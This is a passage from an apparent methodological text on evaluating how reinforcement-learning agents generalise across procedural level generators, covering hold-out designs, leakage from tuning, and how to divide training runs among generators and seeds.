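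The navigation maps of Jestel and colleagues have a milder form of this fault. Corridors in their mazes are 0.5 to 1.25 metres wide. The team raised the minimum to 0.7 metres for the graph generator so that a path planner in a later experiment would have enough free cells. The robot is 0.32 metres long and 0.24 metres wide, so it has less room in the narrowest maze corridors. Some of the difference between scores on mazes and on graph maps may therefore come from width rather than layout. Running both generators with widths of 0.7 to 1.25 metres would test this.

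In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained agents' internal models of the world in one room of a four-room building and tested the predictions in the other rooms. Moving to another room changed both the location and the layout, so they added controls that changed only one of the two. The distinction matters because some of their models received the agent's coordinates as input, and even an identical room elsewhere in the building gives those models coordinates outside the training range.

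## Holding out whole generators

Given a family of generators, the experimenter has to decide which to use for training and which to hold out for the test. The three common designs suit different questions and require different numbers of agents.

### Matrix, leave-one-out and final test set

A *cross-generator matrix* is a table of scores with one row per training generator and one column per test generator. The experimenter trains a separate agent, called a *specialist*, on each of K generators and tests every specialist on all K. The diagonal cells score each specialist on held-out levels from its own generator. The other K(K − 1) cells score specialists on generators they have not trained on, so the matrix shows which kinds of level prepare an agent for which others. It can't show whether variety in training helps, because each specialist trains on only one generator. Researchers also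 use this layout for language-model agents, as in *Gym-V* (2026).

*Leave-one-generator-out* training tests whether variety helps. With K generators, the experimenter trains K agents, each on all the generators but a different one, and tests each agent on the generator it missed. This resembles the usual practice of training on everything available and then using the agent somewhere new. The K scores are not independent, since any two agents share K − 2 training generators. They also probably underestimate slightly how well the final agent will perform, because it can train on all K.

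For a *final test set*, the experimenter sets some generators aside before development starts and scores the finished agents on them once. This needs no extra training, but someone has to write the additional generators, and each one stops being a fair test once the designers adjust their method to its results. Competitions can also keep the test secret. In the learning track of the General Video Game AI competition, entrants received two levels of each game, and the organisers scored the entries on three hidden ones. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, report that even the best entries did no better than a random agent.

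With S training seeds, one method needs the following numbers of agents:

| Design | Agents to train | With K = 4, S = 3 | Held-out tests it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | KS | 12 | 12, one per ordered pair of generators |
| Leave-one-out | KS | 12 | 4, one per generator |
| Final test set of H generators | S | 3 | H, one per generator put aside |

A *combined agent*, which trains on all K generators, is worth adding to a matrix or a leave-one-out test and takes S more training runs. With four generators and three seeds, both designs and the combined agent take 27 runs in total.

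### Four map generators and five policies

Jestel and colleagues filled in a matrix for their four generators of navigation maps (sparse, maze, graph and Wave Function Collapse, or WFC). The simulated robot receives laser scans of its surroundings and the direction and distance to its goal. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or hits something, or after 512 time steps (about 51 simulated seconds).

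The team trained a specialist agent on each of the four generators and a combined agent on all four in equal shares. They used three training seeds for each of the five, making 15 agents, and trained each agent for 100 million steps. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 maps per generator, with random exploration switched off. The table gives the percentage of maps solved, averaged over the three seeds.

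| Agent | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | WFC maps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse specialist | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze specialist | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph specialist | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| WFC specialist | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| Combined agent | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Each row shows one policy's results across the test generators, and each column compares policies on the same maps. The specialists average 91.2% in the four diagonal cells, where they are tested on new maps from their own generator, and 64.3% in the twelve off-diagonal cells. Changing the generator therefore lowers performance by 27 points on average, but individual cells range from 3.3% to 98.7%, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one change.

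For a specialist, the "Mean" column combines the score on its own generator with scores on the three it did not train on, so it is not a held-out average. Without sparse maps, the sparse specialist's mean falls from 50.7% to 34.5%. The held-out averages for the other three specialists are 64.0% (maze), 75.0% (graph) and 83.7% (WFC).

Transfer is strongly asymmetric. The sparse specialist drops from 99.5% on its own maps to 3.3% on mazes, while the maze specialist solves 84.6% of sparse maps, more than the 75.1% it solves on mazes. This is partly because sparse maps are easier than mazes for every policy in the table. One way to adjust for difficulty is to divide each score by the score of the specialist trained on the test generator. The asymmetry remains after this adjustment, with the maze specialist reaching 85% of the sparse specialist's score on sparse maps and the sparse specialist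 reaching 4% of the maze specialist's score on mazes. The adjustment does remove the asymmetry between mazes and graph maps. The maze specialist solves 65.5% of graph maps and the graph specialist only 50.9% of mazes, but both figures are 68% of the score of the specialist trained on those maps.

### Collisions and timeouts

The team also recorded how failed episodes ended. On mazes, the outcomes were as follows, in percent:

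| Trained on | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 3.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Maze | 75.1 | 2.8 | 22.1 |
| Graph | 50.9 | 29.0 | 20.1 |
| WFC | 58.9 | 18.9 | 22.3 |
| Combined | 76.7 | 4.2 | 19.1 |

The sparse specialist drives straight at the goal and hits a wall. All the other policies run out of time in about a fifth of the mazes, whether or not they trained on mazes, and differ almost entirely in how often they collide. The graph and WFC specialists apparently collide because they lack practice in narrow right-angled corridors. The timeouts seem to result from the lack of something that training on mazes does not provide.

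A second experiment suggests that the agents mainly lacked the ability to plan. When the team gave combined agents directions to the next few points on a path planner's route, success on mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. (The starting figure differs from the 76.7% in the table because the team had also changed the reward.) The result also shows that almost all the mazes could be solved within the time limit.

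Timeouts can also come from habits learned on another generator. The maze specialist times out on 40.7% of WFC maps. According to Jestel and colleagues, it drives at a speed suited to corridors, so in open space it overshoots the goal and circles it until the episode ends. A success rate treats timeouts and collisions as equal failures, though most users would not. Averaged over all four generators, the maze specialist collides in 8.7% of episodes and the sparse specialist in 49.2%, a much wider gap than their success rates suggest.

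### What the combined agent's score leaves open

The combined agent has the highest mean, 91.5%, but it trained on all four generators, so this figure measures generalisation to held-out levels and not to a held-out generator. The relevant comparison is the diagonal mean of 91.2%, from the four specialists each tested on its own generator. One agent did as well as the four specialists, with no more training steps than each of them had. This is useful if a single robot must handle four known kinds of building, but it is not direct evidence about a fifth kind. The matrix therefore does not establish Jestel and colleagues' conclusion that the diversity of generators in training is the most important single factor for generalisation.

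The comparison with the best specialist has the same problem. The combined agent leads the WFC specialist by 5.4 points on average, and about four fifths of that lead comes from mazes, which only the combined agent had practised.

Leave-one-out runs would supply the missing evidence. The last two columns give the scores, in percent, against which to read each run.

| Train on | Test on | Best specialist without the test generator | Combined agent |
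|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, graph, WFC | Sparse | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Sparse, graph, WFC | Maze | 58.9 | 76.7 |
| Sparse, maze, WFC | Graph | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| Sparse, maze, graph | WFC | 80.4 | 93.2 |

With three seeds, this takes 12 more agents and 1.2 billion steps, somewhat less than the original experiment. If the agents trained without mazes solved about 59% of them, variety would have added nothing beyond training on WFC maps alone. A score near 77% would mean that agents can learn what they need for mazes from other maps. On sparse and graph maps, the best specialist trained on another kind of map is already within four points of the combined agent, so those two runs can show little benefit from variety. A team with compute for only six more agents would learn more by holding out mazes and WFC maps.

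The only evidence of how the combined agent performs outside its four generators comes from tests on a real robot. The robot reached its goal in a cluttered hall that contained types of obstacles it had not encountered in training. In a maze-like layout, it drove into the same dead end twice and failed. These demonstrations are too few to estimate a success rate.

### A leave-one-out test with text games

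*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a combined agent's score can differ from a held-out result. The agent is a language model that plays ten rounds of a text game in a row. The rounds share a hidden regularity, and the agent can do better in later rounds by noticing it. For example, a game's secret number may always come from the same small set. The team trained one model on four games together and four other models on three games each. The table shows the total reward over ten rounds.

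| Game | Before training | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary (accepting or rejecting candidates) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games helped on the held-out game in every case, by 14% on average, and the team presents this as evidence of a general strategy. But these leave-one-out models gained only about 0.6 points on average over the untrained model, compared with 4.5 for the model trained on all four games, and they gained almost nothing on the secretary game.

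Games differ from each other more than maze algorithms do, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio for maps. *MindTopo* (2026) likewise found uneven transfer when it trained five policies, each on four of five spatial reasoning tasks, and tested each policy on the task left out of its training.

### Levels designed by people

The same team often writes all the generators in a family, so the generators share that team's assumptions. Hand-designed levels can expose these assumptions, and can be treated as the output of a held-out generator whose rules nobody has written down.

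Justesen and colleagues tried this in 2018 with four arcade games. They studied each game's five hand-made levels before writing their generators, so the conditions for transfer were fairly good. They trained agents either at a fixed difficulty or at one that rose as the agent won. For each game, the table uses the training scheme that did better on the hardest generated levels and shows its score as a share of the maximum possible.

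| Game | Hardest generated levels | Five hand-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Solarfox* | 63% | 62% |
| *Zelda* | 66% | 29% |
| *Boulderdash* | 28% | 14% |
| *Frogger* | 57% | 0% |

The good result in *Solarfox* comes from a single trained agent, so it is weaker evidence than the failures in the other games, where the team trained four agents per scheme.

To find out why transfer varied, the team generated 1,000 levels per game, compressed the layouts into a two-dimensional map and looked at where the hand-made levels fell. Distance on this map was a poor guide to transfer. In *Frogger*, one hand-made level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a cluster of generated levels, but the agents failed on those four too, and the team could not say why. In *Boulderdash*, all five hand-made levels lay far from the generated ones, yet agents scored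 well above random on them.

A handful of levels is also too few to train a local specialist, so there is no way to allow for the levels' difficulty. Agents that trained on four of the hand-made *Zelda* levels scored between 7 and 8.2 on those, but only 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth. The 29% in the table may therefore reflect hard levels as well as poor transfer.

Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *GriddlyJS*, addressed the shortage of levels by building a visual editor, which they used to make 100 levels in about eight hours. In their game, the agent gathers materials and builds tools to clear a path to a cherry tree. They trained an agent on random levels and tested it at regular intervals on 100 random and 100 hand-made levels. Throughout training, it solved far more of the random ones. But they built the editor so that people could make harder levels than a random generator would,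 so the drop again reflects both the new generator and the greater difficulty.

Both experiments used old learning methods, so their scores are little evidence of what current agents can do, but the practice continues. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) tests agents on hand-made arenas for a game of laser tag and on Formula 1 tracks, and researchers who study automatic curricula still use a standard set of hand-made mazes.

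### How hold-outs leak

A hold-out leaks when training or tuning uses the test generator, directly or through shared code, and this usually makes the score too high.

Two generators can have different names and still produce similar levels. The WFC generator of Jestel and colleagues has four presets, two of which they call "labyrinth" and "obstacle". The WFC specialist's fairly good results on mazes and sparse maps may be partly due to these presets. Retraining it without the labyrinth preset would show how much that preset contributes, and a leave-one-out test on mazes should include that variant. All four generators also draw the side of the map from the same range, 10 to 20 metres, and leave the same free space around the start and the goal. If agents rely on these shared features, the matrix can't reveal it, because the features are the same in training and testing.

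The held-out terrains of Gilewicz and colleagues raise a similar issue because they consist of stairs, slopes, trenches, blocks and waves, and the training generator already mixes the first four with smooth bumps. The test fairly checks whether the robots can handle familiar features in new arrangements, but they meet no new kind of obstacle. One remedy is to ask somebody who has not seen the code to write another generator from the task description alone.

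**Tuning on the test generator.** Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, propose a way to choose training levels for maze agents. They searched 210 combinations of settings (six level-store sizes, five replay rates and seven values of a sampling parameter). They chose the settings by performance on 12 standard mazes, all but one or two of them hand-made, and then reported results on the same 12. Their agents solved 82.8% on average, against 70.1% for the best rival. The 82.8% is probably too high, because the settings were chosen using the same mazes. The ranking has some independent support, because the method also beat all its rivals on much larger generated mazes that were not used for tuning.

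*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) also tuned on its evaluation levels. But it mainly tuned a rival method and reused those settings for its own method, so the tuning is less likely to have favoured the new method.

Tuning done before the main experiment is easy to overlook. Jestel and colleagues used an automated search to set the learning rate and reward weights. If that search scored candidate settings on maps from all four generators, even the off-diagonal cells are not strictly held-out results.

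During training, researchers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and may report the best one. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each solve 60% of a generator's levels in the long run, and the experimenter tests each on a different random 100. The best will score about 69% by luck alone. Retesting it on fresh levels removes this luck, but information about the test generator still leaks into the choice when the checkpoints really differ and the experimenter picks the one that happens to suit that generator.

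Research on image classifiers has dealt with this problem for longer. There, a "domain" such as photographs or sketches corresponds to a generator. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways to select a model: on validation data from the training domains, by leaving out each training domain in turn, and on the test domain itself ("oracle" selection). *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, rejects oracle selection for benchmarking because it leaks information, but concedes that selecting on the training domains may pick a model that does badly elsewhere. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) offers a compromise, a separate validation domain used only for selection. With generators, this means holding out one for choosing settings and checkpoints, and others for the final score.

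An experimenter who can't set aside a generator for choosing settings can run a second leave-one-out test inside the first. To choose settings for the agent that will be tested on mazes, the experimenter trains agents on two of the other three generators, tests them on the third, and rotates. Four generators form six pairs, so each candidate setting requires training six agents per seed. Without sharing it would require twelve, but each pair serves two of the outer tests.

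### Measuring a leak

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured the leak by selecting models once on the test domain and once on the training domains, then taking the difference between the two test scores. The difference ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points across four groups of image domains. When the same settings had to be used for three test domains at once, the leak shrank by 35% to 79%. This is a good reason to hold out several generators and use one configuration for all of them.

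Leaks of that size would not matter for a fall from 99.5% to 3.3%, but they could change the result of a comparison between the combined agent and a specialist whose scores differ by a point or less. Leaks can also be much larger. According to the clinical framework, most of the reported gains on one artificial benchmark of coloured digits vanished once the test environment was not used for selection.

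Yu and colleagues also found a leak from pretraining. Many image classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. On one benchmark, training only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy on the test domains, and training the whole network gave 65.5%, so most of the performance came from pretraining. For an agent that starts from a pretrained model, the corresponding check is to score that model on the held-out generator before any further training, as Mittal and colleagues did.

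When it is unclear whether the held-out generators leaked into a project's development, the most reliable check is to test the agent on a new generator written after all settings are fixed. If the agent scores much lower on it than on the old held-out generators, the old ones may have leaked, or the new one may be harder or less like the training levels. Training a specialist on the new generator can help to show whether it is harder. If the specialist does about as well there as other specialists do on the old generators, difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but the other two remain possible.

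## How many agents to train, and across how many generators

Training takes far more compute than testing, so the experimenter has to decide how to divide a limited number of training runs among generators. Thirty runs can produce ten agents on each of three generators or one agent on each of thirty. If new generators are easy to make, the two plans take about the same resources, but the second gives a much more precise estimate of how a method performs across the family of generators.

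### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose the experimenter draws K generators from the family and trains S agents on each. Let Y_gs be the result for agent s under generator g. It may be the agent's score on held-out levels or, in a comparison of two methods, the difference between the scores of two agents, one from each method. Then

Y_gs = μ + u_g + e_gs,

where μ is the average over the family, u_g is the amount by which generator g departs from it, and e_gs is the luck of the training seed. Treat the last two as independent, with variances σ_G² and σ_A².

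Averaging the S agents on one generator reduces the variance from luck to σ_A²/S. It leaves u_g as it was, because all S agents share it. The average for one generator therefore has variance σ_G² + σ_A²/S, and averaging over K independently drawn generators divides that sum by K:

Var = σ_G²/K + σ_A²/(KS)

For two methods that share their generators, this is the formula already given for crossed designs, with σ_G² = 2σ_b² and σ_A² = 2σ_e². The product KS is the total number of agents, so with a fixed number of runs the second term is the same however the runs are divided among generators, and the first term falls only if there are more generators.

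The next table applies the formula to 30 agents. The standard deviations, 12 points between generators and 5 points between agents on the same generator, are illustrative.

| Generators × agents on each | Generator term | Agent term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 144.0 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| 3 × 10 | 48.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 × 3 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 15 × 2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
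| 30 × 1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

An experimenter who used the first plan would see only the scatter among 30 agents and calculate a standard error of 5/√30, or 0.9 points. That figure is correct for the one generator but too small by a factor of 13 for the family, and the experimenter could not detect the error from the data.

Real spreads can be this size. Jestel and colleagues tested four specialist navigation agents, each on new maps from its own generator, and the scores had a standard deviation of 11 points. But the spread between seeds can also matter more, as it did for the curriculum of Gilewicz and colleagues, where it was 26 points.

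The balance can also depend on the learning algorithm. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variation in results among task, configuration, seed and evaluation episode. On continuous-control tasks, differences between tasks made up about 75% of the variation for algorithms that learn from one step of experience at a time, but only 24–45% for variants that look several steps ahead. These percentages shouldn't be used to plan other experiments, because tasks differ more than generators for a single task, and a method that fails everywhere has almost no seed variation. They are a reason to measure the variation across both generators and seeds for the method being tested.

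The generator term disappears if the claim concerns only the generators in the test. Someone who wants one robot for four known kinds of building doesn't need to estimate performance on other kinds, and should use every additional run to train another agent on those four.

### Testing finished agents on new generators

The formula assumes that every generator has its own agents. When the question is whether finished agents transfer, the same S agents can attempt levels from all K test generators, and an agent that had an unlucky training run carries its bad luck to every one of them. The variance is then

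Var = σ_A²/S + σ_G²/K + σ_AG²/(KS),

where σ_AG² measures how much particular agents suit particular generators. Extra test generators are a cheap way to reduce the second term, but they do nothing for the first.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used a formula of this form with individual maps in place of generators. It compared 30 agents with memory and 30 without in small grid worlds, testing them all on the same 64 maps. Among the agents without memory, the standard deviation was about 30 points between maps and 6 between seeds. With 64 maps, the map term alone gives a 95% interval of more than ±7 points, so training more agents can't bring the precision of a claim about new maps to ±5 points. Estimating the difference between the two kinds of agent to within ±5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim concerns those 64 maps and 178 if it concerns new ones. Adding maps would take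 far less work than training 178 pairs of agents. The same reasoning applies to someone who has tested many agents on two or three held-out generators.

### Why each generator needs more than one agent

One agent on each of 30 generators gives the smallest standard error in the table. That standard error is also easy to estimate correctly, because the scatter of the 30 scores includes both sources of variation. But you can't tell from the scatter alone which source is responsible. In the example, the 30 scores would have a standard deviation of 13 points, and the same would be true if the spread were 5 points between generators and 12 between agents. A method that depends strongly on the generator might need more varied training levels, while one that is unreliable on every generator might need a more stable training procedure.

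Two agents per generator are enough to separate the variance between agents trained on the same generator (σ_A²) from the variance between generators (σ_G²). Half the squared difference between the two agents estimates σ_A², and averaging over all generators makes this estimate more precise. The variance of the generators' averages estimates σ_G² + σ_A²/2, so subtracting half the first estimate leaves an estimate of σ_G². With S agents per generator, the experimenter subtracts the estimate of σ_A²/S instead. When generators differ little, the estimate of σ_G² can be negative by chance, and experimenters usually report it as zero.

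With the illustrative spreads, going from 30 generators with one agent each to 15 with two each raises the standard error from 2.4 to 3.2 points. A compromise is to use 20 generators and train a second agent on ten of them, which gives 2.9 points. The experimenter should pick those ten at random before seeing any results. Repeating only the low-scoring runs would push the average up, since some of them were just unlucky.

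### When a new generator is expensive

The discussion so far has ignored the work of making a new generator. There is almost none if a program draws new settings from a numerical range, but a new construction algorithm can take a programmer several days, including the time to check that its levels are solvable.

Let c_G be the cost of adding a generator and c_A the cost of training an agent, in the same unit. K generators with S agents each cost K(c_G + S·c_A), so a budget C pays for K = C/(c_G + S·c_A) generators. Putting this into the variance formula gives

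Var = (σ_G² + σ_A²/S)(c_G + S·c_A)/C.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on S. One is σ_G²·c_A·S, which grows with S, and the other is σ_A²·c_G/S, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

S = √[(c_G·σ_A²)/(c_A·σ_G²)].

This result does not depend on the budget C, so a larger budget should go toward more generators, with the same number of agents on each.

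With a spread of 12 points between generators and 5 between agents, the optimum is 0.4 agents per generator if a generator costs the same as an agent, which in practice means one. The optimum is 1.3 if a generator costs ten times as much as an agent and 2.9 if it costs fifty times as much. Since S has to be a whole number, one agent per generator is more efficient than two until a generator costs about 11.5 times as much as an agent. The usual reason to train a second agent is therefore to separate the variances, and the experimenter can use the formula to decide when to train more than two. If the spreads are reversed, with 5 points between generators and 12 between agents, the optimum is 2.4 agents even at equal costs.

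### How many seeds a comparison needs within one generator

For a claim about a single generator, or about each generator separately, only the number of seeds matters. Suppose an experimenter trains n agents with each of two methods, and scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

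n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models, using a measured spread across seeds of about 5 percentage points. Supporting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. Verma notes that many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody trains a hundred agents to support one.

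The σ in the formula has to be the spread between independent training runs. The variation between one agent's checkpoints and the sampling error from a limited number of test levels can each be much smaller than this, so using either as σ can make a handful of seeds look sufficient.

A lower σ also reduces the number of runs needed. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing a model's weights in a compressed four-bit format cut the spread across seeds to about a third, and the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. However, compressing the weights changes the training set-up, so the saving is useful only to someone willing to draw conclusions about the compressed version.

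*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating σ from a small pilot of perhaps ten seeds. This is sensible, but the estimate will be rough. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true σ extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the pilot's estimate. The required number of seeds is proportional to σ², so if the pilot's estimate implies 16 seeds, the number needed could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 53. A pilot of three runs is close to useless for this purpose because the interval extends from half to six times the estimate. It is safer to plan with a σ somewhat above the pilot's estimate.

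Patterson and colleagues advise pairing agents, for example by giving both methods the same random seed, and analysing the differences within pairs. If a seed gives both agents a difficult start, the difficulty cancels out. How much pairing helps depends on what the seed controls. In the grid-world experiment, Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a gap of 20 points takes 3 pairs, a gap of 10 takes 11 and a gap of 5 takes 43. These figures imply that the paired differences had a spread of about 11.7 points. Independent runs with the same individual spreads would have given 12.0, so pairing by seed gained almost nothing. The two agents had different network architectures, so sharing a seed presumably did not make their training runs alike.

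Three pairs is also an optimistic figure, because the calculation treats the spread as known. If the spread has to be estimated from the same three pairs, the test must use Student's t-distribution, and the difference has to reach 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. A 20-point gap would then pass the test less than 40% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about five pairs.

### What a handful of runs can miss

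Researchers have mostly used far fewer runs than these formulas require. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues reviewed the practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) and found that 3 to 10 runs per task were normal. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see what results smaller experiments would have given. Published scores were often far from the long-run average, and for one pair of algorithms the published order was probably wrong. Comparisons that used the median score across games needed about 50 to 100 runs.

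Few teams could train that many, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended tools that make better use of small samples. One, the stratified bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the existing runs, separately for each task, to estimate how much the overall score varies. Another, the interquartile mean, averages the middle half of the scores. It is less sensitive to extreme results than the mean and varies less from sample to sample than the median. Three runs are still too few with either tool, and the team found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow at that number.

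A robust average can also hide the rare, serious failures that an experimenter most needs to know about. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of agents trained with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, failed badly on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case the average looks too high, the spread looks too small, and several common confidence intervals miss the true average. In this example, about 20 runs were enough to reflect the spread and 30 to estimate the average well. Detecting the failures can take more runs, since 30 runs still have a 21% chance of including none, and 59 are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. When such failures do appear, the interquartile mean drops them, so Patterson and colleagues warn against choosing it simply to save runs.

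Faster simulators have since made it possible to measure directly how much each additional seed helps. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the algorithms remained unclear.

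Three seeds gave narrower intervals than 20 on two of the tasks, a robot arm that reaches for a target and an agent that pushes a block. The first three runs had similar scores by chance, and the next 17 revealed a wider spread. Even when scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three runs is less than half its true value 22% of the time, and an experimenter who stops at three has no reason to suspect the narrow interval that results.

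Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results and describe the benefit of going beyond five as small on most tasks. With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks but still about ±30% on the hardest. Whether the benefit of more seeds is small depends on the difference one wants to detect. An interval of ±22% is too wide to distinguish methods that differ by 10%. For a given spread, going from 5 seeds to 20 narrows the interval by about 60%.

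### The seed spread depends on the generator

The CRAX results also show that no single number of seeds suits every environment. The number needed can vary even when only a generator's settings change, as Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to adapt quickly to new goals. Each agent was a point on a plane, and each task gave it a different place to reach. They changed only the range from which the generator drew the goal's coordinates, and trained five agents for each range.

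| Range of each goal coordinate | Agents that converged, out of five |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 |
| −1.0 to 1.0 | 2 |
| −2.0 to 2.0 | 1 |

A researcher who had tried only the second range would have called the method stable. That range was the standard one, and Mehta and colleagues took all other settings from earlier work that had used it. Some of the instability may therefore come from settings that suited one generator but not the others. Five agents per range is also a small sample. If agents were equally likely to converge in both ranges, a split as uneven as five converging in one range and three in the other would occur 44% of the time, and a split as uneven as five and one would occur about 5% of the time.

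When training either works or fails, the spread in scores between seeds depends on how often it fails. If a share p of the agents converge, and converged agents score h points more than the others, the standard deviation between agents is at least h√[p(1 − p)]. With h = 80 points, it is at least 17 points when 95% converge and 40 points when half do. A pilot on an easy generator, where nearly every agent succeeds, will therefore underestimate how many agents are needed for harder generators.

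Smaller differences matter too, because the required number of seeds grows with the variance. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports how much results varied across seeds for four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data, in four environments. Averaged over the algorithms, the spread ranged from 5.0 to 6.6 points depending on the environment. For combinations of algorithm and environment, it ranged from about 3.5 to 7.5 points, so the most variable combination needs nearly five times as many seeds as the least variable for the same precision.

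If σ_A² differs between generators, the variance formula still works with the average σ_A² over the family. A pilot should therefore train two or three agents on each of several generators instead of ten on one. Reporting the share of failed agents for each generator is also useful, because an average can't distinguish a generator on which all agents do moderately well from one on which half of them fail.

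### Very cheap and very expensive agents

If training an agent takes little enough compute, most of these limits disappear. The 3,000 CoinRun agents in *Leveraging weights signals* trained for only 150,000 steps each. Their total of 450 million steps is less than Cobbe and colleagues used for two agents, at 256 million steps each. With 3,000 agents, an experimenter can measure the spread of scores to within about 3% if the scores are roughly normal, and has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one agent in a thousand.

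But all 3,000 agents trained on levels from one generator, and the same number of runs could cover 300 variants of it with ten agents each. Under the illustrative spreads, the standard error for the family would then be 0.7 points instead of 12. Agents trained for only 150,000 steps have barely begun to learn, though, and a finding about them may not hold after 256 million steps. When the team compared its own training method with the standard one, it trained 30 agents per method for a million steps each. By the power formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

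Studies of large models often use a single training run. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language models for tasks such as online shopping, each of the original main results comes from one run with seed 0, and some additional experiments use two. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of teams of agents, trains one policy per method and tests each on 100 new worlds. It correctly states that its comparisons hold only for that one training draw.

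The result of a single training run can be very misleading. To correct particular mistakes, Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites. For one mistake, in which the model overlooked a filter it should have clicked, they repeated the training with five seeds. The retrained models made the right click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of new cases.

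Sahu and Pandey also varied the sample of training data and the seed together for three such corrections. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation. On the hardest correction, the choice of data explained 48%, so repeating the training on the same data would have missed about half the uncertainty. On the other two, the largest share came from differences between runs that neither the data nor the seed explained. Parallel hardware does not always carry out calculations in the same order, so repeating a seed may not reproduce a run. A fresh sample of data is like a new generator in that it can change the result in ways that changing only the seed would not show.

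### A planning table

The next table gives plans for three budgets when agents train from scratch under each generator. It uses the same illustrative spreads of 12 and 5 points. The "detectable effect" is the true effect that a two-sided test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time, with each generator's average as one observation. Runs are counted per method, so comparing two methods takes twice as many. In that comparison, the spreads refer to the differences between paired agents.

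| Budget | Source of the generators | Generators × agents on each | Runs per method | Standard error (points) | Detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Settings drawn by a program | 6 × 2 | 12 | 5.1 | 18 |
| Small | Algorithms written by hand | 4 × 3 | 12 | 6.2 | 26 |
| Medium | Settings drawn by a program | 20 × 2 | 40 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Medium | Algorithms written by hand | 8 × 5 | 40 | 4.3 | 14 |
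| Large | Settings drawn by a program | 100 × 2 | 200 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Large | Algorithms written by hand | 20 × 10 | 200 | 2.7 | 8 |

A small budget can reveal a collapse as large as the sparse specialist's on mazes, but it can't rank two good methods. It can also serve as a pilot. The experimenter estimates both spreads from the 12 runs, substitutes them for 12 and 5 in the formulas, and uses the results to plan the main test.

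Using ten agents on each of twenty generators estimates the overall average hardly more precisely than using two on each, and takes five times as many runs. The extra agents are worth training only if the experimenter also wants to know how the method does on each generator. The standard error of a single generator's average is 3.5 points with two agents and 1.6 with ten. A failure that affects one agent in ten also has a 65% chance of appearing at least once among ten agents, compared with 19% among two.

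If the pilot shows a much larger spread between agents, the small plans lose the most precision. With a spread of 26 points between seeds, the worst case in Gilewicz and colleagues, the standard error of the six-generator plan rises from 5.1 to 9.0 points. Training more agents per generator is then worthwhile even when new generators take few resources to build.

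## How many evaluation episodes, on which levels, against what reference

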